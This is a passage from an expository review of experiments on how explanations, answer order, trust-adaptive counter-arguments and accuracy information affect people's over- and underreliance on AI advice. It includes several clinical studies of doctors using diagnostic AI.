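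Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having money at stake would make people decline more questions, but that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did in any of the three experiments. In the last one, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. Without money at stake, people declined 35% of the questions when they had no AI and 1% when they saw its answer.

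The researchers argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, because the AI was so unreliable. But participants did not know that the questions suited the AI poorly. Under the payment rule, anyone who thought the AI was more likely than not to be right would have expected to gain by giving its answer. Their mistake may have been to expect too much of the AI, like the students who relied on the chatbot from the first conversation.

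The experiments also had no group that received the same answers from a person or a website, so any ready-made answer might have had a similar effect. They also did not test an AI that is usually right, and answering more questions could be an improvement with such an AI.

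## Changing when an explanation is shown

Many experiments measure reliance by asking people for an answer before showing them the advice. This might also protect people from wrong advice, since they have already thought about the question and can compare the advice with their own answer. Another idea is to show explanations only when a user's trust is very low or very high, arguing for the advice when trust is low and against it when trust is high. Both ideas change when people see an explanation, not how the system produces it.

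### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors stop and think before they settle on a diagnosis. The researchers suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, people need something to make them read even a good explanation.

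The 199 participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

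The study compared showing the suggestion and explanation immediately with three forcing designs. One made participants answer first and then revise, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. Each person tried two of the designs in the study, with twelve scored meals in each.

| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Forcing designs |
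|---|---|---|---|
| **Found the right ingredient, all meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| **Chose the AI's wrong ingredient** | – | 64% | 48% |
| **Made the best swap, all meals** | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| **Made the best swap when the AI was wrong** | 18% | 3% | 9% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. For the whole swap, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a change that was not significant. Even with these designs, people did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

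Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals. The averages in the table imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72% of the time with an immediate explanation and 67% with a forcing design. This drop may be due to chance, but it applies to three times as many meals as the gain when the AI was wrong, so the two almost cancel out.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Every reported group that had the AI also had its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the forcing designs would have worked as well without explanations.

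### Did people dislike the designs that helped them?

According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the evidence for this is weaker than the claim suggests. People did find the forcing designs more complex, but forcing and immediate explanations did not differ significantly in average trust (3.72 and 3.91 out of 5) or in how much people wanted to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78).

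The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. But people who trust an AI tend to follow its errors however it is designed, so these correlations could appear even if nobody minded being made to think.

The half of the participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking showed a clearer dislike of the forcing designs. They trusted these designs significantly less than immediate explanations (3.56 compared with 3.89) and were less keen to use them. The other half rated the two about equally.

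Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else. When the AI was wrong, forcing did mostly help this group with the whole swap, raising their accuracy from 2% to 11%. The others' accuracy rose only from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, improving from 8% to 29% for those who enjoyed thinking hard and from 9% to 26% for the rest.

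### The opposite result with student records

In their experiment on student support, Spillner and colleagues tested the effect of having people answer before seeing the AI's prediction. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants got no feedback during the experiment. Of the 298 people in the analysis, 152 saw the AI's prediction immediately and 146 had to make their own first.

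Answering first significantly increased overreliance, making the odds of accepting a wrong prediction about 1.6 times as high. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong predictions would accept about 61%. Neither explanations nor participants' knowledge of the subject had a significant effect on overreliance.

When people answered before seeing the AI's prediction, their initial answers were right 67% of the time. Across the whole experiment, people's final answers were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

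The order did interact with explanations, but only in its effect on reported trust, which participants rated on a five-point scale.

| | Saw the prediction immediately | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| **Explanation** | 3.09 | 3.34 |

Explanations slightly lowered trust when people saw the prediction immediately and slightly raised it when they gave their own answer first. Testing only one procedure would have shown only one of these effects.

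The pattern was similar for domain knowledge. People who thought they knew enough about the subject reported more trust when they answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while people who thought they knew little reported more when they saw it immediately. Spillner and colleagues suggest that the first group trusted the AI because it confirmed their own reasoning. The speed-dating experiments showed why trusting an AI for that reason would be risky.

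But participants rated their own knowledge only after judging all 15 students. Often agreeing with the AI might have made some participants feel both more knowledgeable and more trusting.

### Why the two experiments might disagree

Thinking first may help only when it gives people something to check the advice against. In the meal task, someone who had already noticed a large portion of rice in the photograph could see that the AI had overlooked it. With the student records, people had no such check, because nobody can look up whether a second-year student will graduate. The explanations didn't help either, since they always listed the three facts that best fitted the prediction, even when it was wrong.

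Spillner and colleagues think that people who had spent time on their own choice became more open to the AI's. They point out that a lack of effort would have had the opposite effect, because careless participants would have accepted whatever they were shown at the start but kept their own answer if they had already given one.

Another possibility is that answering first committed some people to a mistake. Everyone saw the same four wrong predictions from the AI. If a participant had already misjudged one of those students, the prediction would have seemed to confirm their answer. Spillner and colleagues count such cases as overreliance, but they do not report how many there were.

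The two studies are also only loosely comparable. The fall in overreliance in the meal study is a combined result for three forcing designs, only one of which made people answer first. Spillner and colleagues tested only that design.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite one experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they answered first, and another in which answering first improved performance. They note that people could improve in this way by following more advice, if the AI is more accurate than they are. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI advice introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

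In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but most commercial chatbots answer immediately. If the order changes how people respond to explanations, results from these studies may not apply to those chatbots. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking people for their own answer first during research, to learn how their judgement complements the AI's, and then perhaps dropping that step in the finished system.

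### Do users have to verify?

In February 2026, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues rejected the idea that explanations can calibrate trust in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. Their position paper covers explanations that a separate method produces after a complex model has given its answer. They argue that fluent explanations encourage people to defer to the AI, and that calibrating trust requires safeguards that make users verify its advice, such as having to answer "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

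Their main evidence is the meal experiment, which they say found that people treat explanations as a general signal of competence. But that claim comes from the paper's introduction, where Buçinca and colleagues describe earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. The meal experiment could not have tested it, because none of the reported groups saw the AI's suggestions without explanations. In the maze experiments, written lists of steps did not increase overreliance, which is also evidence against the claim as a general rule.

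In Spillner's study, explanations did not reduce overreliance on the student records, as Afroogh and colleagues would expect. But a well-known forcing design increased overreliance, which weakens the rest of the critique. Making people do something before they accept advice is therefore not enough to make their reliance appropriate.

Answering first makes people think about the problem, but it doesn't make them examine the AI's answer, which is what the critique recommends. Someone who has to write down why a prediction might be wrong may notice a weakness they would have missed if they had only given their own opinion. Spillner and colleagues did not test this, so their result doesn't show that verification fails. But when predictions are about a student's future, asking for reasons might just produce plausible objections whether the predictions are right or wrong.

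Afroogh and colleagues ultimately want qualified experts, rather than users, to do most of the verification by testing and certifying AI systems. Regulators approved paracetamol in much the same way, relying on clinical trials although nobody fully understood how the drug worked. But a support worker could not tell from certification which of the student predictions are wrong.

### How well trust ratings predict reliance

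Designers can limit interventions to moments when a user trusts the system too much or too little, instead of making everyone think harder. This works only if trust ratings help predict what the user will do next.

In Spillner's experiment, reported trust had a correlation of 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so differences in trust accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement. Reported trust had the same correlation with how often people switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it.

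*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a stronger correlation of 0.425 in a fact-checking task, which accounts for about 18% of the variance. But the paper also reports negative correlations within its groups, which are hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure.

Reliance also depends on things other than the quality of the advice. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because AI was socially easier to approach. A student who is embarrassed to ask a lecturer may use a chatbot they don't particularly trust.

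These figures compare different people, and most are based on a single overall rating of trust. A rating could be more useful for tracking the same person from one decision to the next.

### Arguing for the advice, or against it

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used trust ratings in this way. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated, from 0 to 10, how much they trusted the AI to help them. The system used the latest rating, so it did not have to estimate trust.

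University graduates answered school-level science questions with two options and were right 67% of the time without the AI. Medical doctors diagnosed simulated patients from a description of symptoms, choosing among four conditions, and were right 74% of the time without the AI. The simulated AI was right on 71% of the problems. In an additional version of the science task, it was right on only 64% and overstated its confidence.

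Without any intervention, people with higher trust switched to the AI's answer more often. The correlations ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95, compared with Spillner's 0.25. These figures are not directly comparable because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and compared the averages, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

The doctors' errors depended strongly on their trust. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

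The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons against it when trust was above 8. GPT-4o wrote these supporting explanations and counter-explanations in advance. One science question was which property of water makes it good at dissolving salts, and the correct answer was its strong polarity. In the supporting explanation, GPT-4o described how polar water molecules pull the salt apart. In the counter-explanation, it wrote that polarity was the main reason but that a low pH might also help.

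A reader who knows some chemistry can see that this objection is weak. If the AI had wrongly chosen low pH, an argument against its answer could have pointed to the right one. A counter-explanation can therefore help people tell good advice from bad, provided they know enough to judge the argument.

### Where the headline figures come from

Srinivasan and Thomason first tested the two kinds of explanation in separate experiments, with 30 people per condition for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The table compares each kind against no intervention. It covers only decisions where the person's first answer differed from the AI's and the person's trust was low or high enough to trigger an explanation.

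| | Reasons for the advice, low trust | Reasons against the advice, high trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Error the explanation was meant to reduce** | Underreliance fell by 13–31% | Overreliance fell by 10–23% |
| **Total inappropriate reliance** | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| **Final accuracy** | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the three versions of the task. The abstract's figures of up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy are the best results from the two columns, the 38% from supporting explanations at low trust and the 20% from counter-explanations at high trust. Neither figure measures the improvement over a whole session. Counter-explanations helped less when the researchers counted all disagreements, regardless of the person's trust. Supporting explanations helped most on science questions with the overconfident AI, not among the doctors.

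Total inappropriate reliance, the underreliance rate plus the overreliance rate, helps show whether an explanation merely makes people accept more advice. If it makes them accept 20 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice, underreliance falls by 20 points, overreliance rises by 20, and the total stays the same. The total falls only when people become better at telling right advice from wrong.

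Timing seems to have mattered as well as content. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. On science questions with the overconfident AI, always showing counter-explanations made people with high trust do worse. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop taking them seriously.

Bansal and colleagues showed users the case for a second answer when the AI was unsure, but accuracy did not improve. Srinivasan and Thomason used a similar method, but showed the opposing case when the user trusted the AI too much. Their method could therefore cover errors the AI made with high confidence, which the earlier method did not.

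In another experiment, one group saw both kinds of explanation in the same session, and which kind they saw depended on their trust at the time. This group had the highest accuracy and the lowest total inappropriate reliance for both science questions and diagnoses.

The main results come from small samples. Only some people's trust became very low or very high, and those whose trust stayed there contributed more decisions than the rest. In most conditions, fewer than ten people made enough decisions at those trust levels for the researchers to calculate an individual rate of over- or underreliance. The explanations could also affect which decisions counted by changing people's trust. If a good explanation restored someone's trust, their later decisions no longer appeared in the low-trust results, so the decisions being compared may have come from different kinds of people.

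### Slowing people down

A counter-explanation gives people an argument and makes them stop to read it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether stopping alone was enough by using two ten-second delays with the science questions and no explanations.

When trust was high, people saw the AI's answer and then had to wait before making their final choice. The wait reduced inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from the pause. When trust was low, people saw a message that the AI was thinking before its answer appeared. The message did not help, and it was untrue because the answer was already available.

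During the first delay, people could compare the AI's answer with their own, but during the second they had only the answer they had already given, so they had nothing new to examine.

### Using the method outside an experiment

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried the method with a real language model, the older Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each science question ten times with reasoning, and its most common answer became the advice. The system took reasons for and against that advice from the same ten responses. Each group had 30 people, and the table shows decisions made at low or high trust after a disagreement.

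| | No intervention | Explanations matched to trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Underreliance at low trust** | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| **Overreliance at high trust** | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| **Total inappropriate reliance, low and high trust combined** | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| **Final accuracy, low and high trust combined** | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a total of 100%. A total of 83.5% therefore means people accepted right advice only 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With the explanations, the difference was 31.8 points.

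This version had no counter-explanation to show users with high trust when all ten responses gave the same wrong answer, because none of the responses contained an argument for the other option. The model would also have reported complete confidence in that answer, so users were probably least likely to suspect these errors.

A working system would also need to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried to predict trust ratings from session data such as the AI's accuracy on the last five problems or the difference between its accuracy and the user's. Predictions from their five methods had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.51 with the real ratings, and the methods were poor at detecting very low or very high trust. Asking users directly may be more practical. In a separate check, people who had to rate their trust behaved much like people who did not, although users might tire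 of rating a chatbot after every answer.

Even an accurate rating of a user's trust doesn't show whether that trust is misplaced. A rating of 9 is too high for an AI that is right 64% of the time, but reasonable for one that is right 98% of the time. With a fixed threshold, the second system would keep showing users arguments against its good advice, even though they were right to trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's real accuracy instead, which requires knowing that accuracy for the kind of question the user is asking.

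Participants also learned the correct answer after every problem, so their trust could respond to the AI's successes and failures. Without that feedback, a low trust rating might reflect a general dislike of AI, and a high one might reflect only how often the AI agreed with the user. Because everyone in these experiments answered before seeing the AI's advice, it is unclear whether the method would work in a chatbot that answers immediately.

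A company could use the same technique to sell its product by showing persuasive reasons whenever a user becomes doubtful and never showing reasons against. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against such manipulation and recommend telling users that the assistant is tracking their trust. Users who know this might discount the supporting reasons because those reasons appear only when their trust is low. None of the experiments tested whether the method still works once users know about it.

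## Clinicians using AI diagnoses

Most of the experiments so far tested students or people recruited online. But doctors have years of training in the decisions they make, and regulators count on that training. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers of medical AI to make their software's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that by early 2026 the agency had cleared 1,400 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

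### Heatmaps that pointed at bone

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians reject an AI's advice when the explanation for it is bad. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of patients in respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

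The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the two kinds of AI model that advised the clinicians. One was reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased the other, for example by making it rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with the reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models Improve Clinicians' Diagnostic Accuracy*, 226 of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions behind each prediction, and 231 did not.

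Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

| | Sound model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction only** | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| **Prediction with heatmap** | +4.4 | −9.0 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, which Healthcare Dive reports was not a significant improvement.

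The biased model's heatmaps highlighted the bones instead of the lungs, because bone density reveals a patient's age. Fok and Weld had accepted that highlighting can sometimes expose such an obvious mistake. Every clinician knows that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so a lack of medical knowledge can't be the main reason they missed the model's mistake. Jabbour points out that clinicians also have to understand what a heatmap shows. Some may have thought the colour over the spine was just drawn imprecisely, when it was a sign that the model had used the wrong evidence.

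A clinician who reads the heatmap correctly still has to make the diagnosis without the AI's help, since an 80-year-old may have pneumonia anyway.

### A box or a similar X-ray

In 2022, another team gave chest X-rays to 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight cases with advice from a simulated AI that was right on six. Some saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supported the AI's diagnosis, while the others saw a typical X-ray of another patient with that diagnosis.

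| Physicians' accuracy | Box around the region | Similar X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| **When the advice was right** | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| **When the advice was wrong** | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Boxes were significantly better than similar X-rays when the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the small difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two wrong diagnoses, too few to rule out a real effect. Across all cases, physicians were right 76% of the time with boxes and 71% with similar X-rays. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, so the boxes brought physicians to about its level.

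One patient had a broken rib. When the AI correctly identified the fracture, 64% of physicians who saw a box on the X-ray gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a similar X-ray from another patient. A fracture is easy to overlook, and another patient's X-ray doesn't show where to look for it. Similar examples had worked well for identifying leaves, but those participants also saw the closest lookalikes from other species. The physicians saw only an example of the AI's diagnosis, so they had no alternative to compare it with.

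When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes also depended on the physician's specialty and the AI's stated confidence. Boxes helped non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that high-confidence advice with a box is especially persuasive to non-radiologists, while radiologists are especially sceptical of low-confidence advice that comes with only a similar X-ray.

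That breakdown covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show which group was better at resisting errors. But radiologists rated correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice by a wider margin than the other physicians did, which suggests that they noticed more of the mistakes.

Physicians also agreed with the AI faster when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers interpret fast agreement as "reliance without verification". A box could also speed up verification by showing people where to look, as the drawn path did in the mazes, but then physicians should have caught more of the wrong diagnoses, and there is no sign that they did.

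Every physician in this experiment saw some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than a diagnosis alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that made this comparison with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw highlighting. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered, or 15.7%, to be at low risk of bias.

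### Written reasons for doctors and the public

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared written reasons with older kinds of explanation. In the study, 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the twelve. Everyone saw its answer and confidence score, and most also saw a heatmap, similar images or reasons written by GPT-4V, an early language model that could interpret images. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

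| What people saw with the answer | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence score only** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| **Heatmap** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| **Written reasons** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Written reasons did better overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the confidence score alone, they added 4.8 points on the images the AI got right and subtracted another 6.5 on those it got wrong. If those effects stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written reasons would do more harm than good below about 58% accuracy.

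GPT-4V wrote explanations to fit the AI's diagnosis. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's uneven shape and colour as signs of cancer. The mole did look somewhat uneven, so a person without medical training had little reason to doubt the explanation.

Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from written reasons (17.7 points), although this difference was not significant. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy.

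*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu telling MIT that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The evidence about beginners is fairly strong, but the evidence that the physicians resisted errors is weaker than it looks. Bad advice can't much lower the accuracy of someone who gets only one case in nine right. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without any change in accuracy.

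A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task has a similar problem. The researchers call people "deferential" if they were right on some cases where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. More of the students than of the physicians met this definition. But the label also fits anyone who rejected the AI's wrong answers and gave wrong answers of their own, which less skilled people will do more often.

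The style of a written explanation may also affect how specialists respond to it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists who had help from a language model. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of their results, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Explanations that gave reasons for and against every option had seemed to help people answer law school questions, so listing alternatives may help only when they come with an argument the reader can check.

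### Right advice that doctors rejected

Doctors can also lose accuracy by ignoring an AI that is right. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 people to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Everyone read each scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's answer, and once with the answer and annotations on the scan. The *Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 other physicians and trainees, and the AI was right 80% of the time (Yesil, 2026, *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*).

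Rejecting correct advice lowered performance more than following wrong advice did, and people tended to reject correct advice when they were unsure. Annotations reduced this underreliance and made people more accurate, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

Yesil reports that correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time with this advice. The comparison is between annotated advice and no AI, so part of the gain comes from the AI's answer rather than the annotations.

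Underreliance can cause more errors than overreliance simply because an accurate AI gives people more right advice to reject. Suppose a clinician reads 50 scans with an AI that is right on 40 of them. If the clinician rejects 15% of the AI's right answers and follows 40% of its wrong ones, six errors come from underreliance and four from overreliance, even though the clinician's error rate is much lower when the AI is right.

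In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, physicians who saw boxes made 42 wrong diagnoses after correct advice and 146 after wrong advice, though they might have made some of those 146 mistakes without the AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that underreliance is always the bigger problem. It also has to consider how each error affects the patient, since a missed bleed is usually worse than a false alarm.

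Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their minds. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify 24 sets of images as benign or malignant before and after seeing an AI's advice. They used the same two ratios as the hotel-review experiment.

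| | Cases | Ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the AI was right at first** | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) |
| **Only the dermatologist was right at first** | 569 | 487 (85.6%) |

The dermatologists gained 139 right answers by switching and lost 82, so their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. It would have risen by about 15 points if they had always taken the AI's answer.

The table gives no sign that these experts' high self-reliance reflected an ability to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 10.0% of the disagreements where it was right and 14.4% of those where it was wrong. Küper and colleagues do report stronger reliance on right advice than on wrong advice, but the effect was very small. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less.

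Researchers have found the same reluctance in other specialties. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans and heart traces. Participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and its advice improved their accuracy by only two percentage points. They ignored the AI more often than they followed it too readily, and ignoring it did more harm. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examining the oesophagus disregarded correct advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Correct advice led them to fix a mistake in about 8%.

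### Experienced radiologists who followed errors

Radiologists reading mammograms made the opposite mistake. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
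|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the AI was right but a large one when it was wrong. This fits the idea from the insect experiment that expertise protects people by letting them recognise errors. Even so, the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that the AI got wrong.

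Comparing the two experiments can't establish why the radiologists followed so many errors while the dermatologists rejected so much good advice, because the tasks and AI systems also differed. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have given the radiologists too much confidence in the AI. The dermatologists had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change their answer.

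Some apparent overreliance may also be coincidence. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw a wrong AI suggestion in 51 consultations and gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 (57%). The AI also ran in the background of consultations where physicians couldn't see it. It was wrong in 47 of those, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 (40%). The difference was not significant. Without this comparison, all 29 matching errors would have looked like overreliance.

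Doctors and AI systems often share mistakes because they look at the same evidence. Kong and colleagues showed with a model that advice can do harm when users treat shared evidence as a second opinion. Radiologists seem to make that error. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report that radiologists fail to account for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. They also report that radiologists give the AI's information too little weight, which would partly protect them from counting the same evidence twice.

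Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases are best given to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

### Radiologists at work

Experiments leave out interruptions, long shifts and responsibility for real patients. There is less evidence from daily practice, and it is not encouraging. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* reports a study of 9,954 head scans from 2021 at one medical centre. AI assistance did not significantly improve radiologists' accuracy or the speed of their reports. Overall accuracy alone can't show whether radiologists ignored useful alerts or the AI rarely flagged anything they had missed.

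*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists who used a similar tool, suggests that both are possible. Half said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only two said they trusted it when it didn't. Radiologists who trust an AI only when it agrees with them may feel more confident in their readings, but they won't use it to correct their mistakes.

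Their distrust may still have been reasonable, since only 12 of the 65 found the frequency of false alarms acceptable. False alarms can be common even with a fairly accurate tool, because most scans show no bleeding. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the tool flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest. It then raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones. A radiologist who sees no bleed on a flagged scan would have good reason to doubt the alarm. The survey recorded only attitudes, so it doesn't show how many correct alarms the radiologists dismissed.

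### Accuracy on similar past cases

Knowing an AI's overall accuracy doesn't help doctors spot its errors, but knowing how often it was right on similar cases might. Suppose an AI is right for 95% of patients in one group, which makes up 60% of the total, and for 57.5% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 80%. A doctor who is right 70% of the time in both groups would be right 85% of the time by following the AI for the first group and their own judgement for the second.

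In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026) recommend showing doctors how accurate the AI has been on similar past cases. They report that in a controlled study of 272 people, this information improved decisions, while stating the AI's overall accuracy did not. People made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system any better.

None of this evidence comes from medical decisions. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying experiment, in which US adults recruited online predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The researchers chose this task partly because it required no expert knowledge. Participants judged 40 people with an AI that was right about 32 of them, and learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

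One group worked without the AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions. The other three groups saw the predictions and either a statement that the AI was 80% accurate, its confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. The researchers calculated its accuracy for similar people by training a second, simpler model to sort people into groups by how often the AI was right about them.

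The two papers describe the results differently. The 2025 paper reported that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions, and that accuracy on similar cases was only slightly better than confidence scores at helping people judge when to trust the AI. The later paper's claim that overall accuracy did not help at all is hard to reconcile with the first of these findings, unless the two papers use different comparison groups.

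The 2026 paper also reports that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. This is surprising because the researchers had selected cases in which the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar people always supported the same decision. Whenever confidence was above 80%, so was accuracy, so both figures gave people reason to accept the wrong prediction. Perhaps the accuracy figure was less extreme, so people who saw it stayed more cautious.

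A hospital would also need enough past cases to calculate a useful figure. If an AI was right on 20 of 25 similar patients, its accuracy for such patients could plausibly be from about 60% to 90%. Defining similarity more broadly would include more cases and make the figure more precise, but less relevant to the doctor's current patient.
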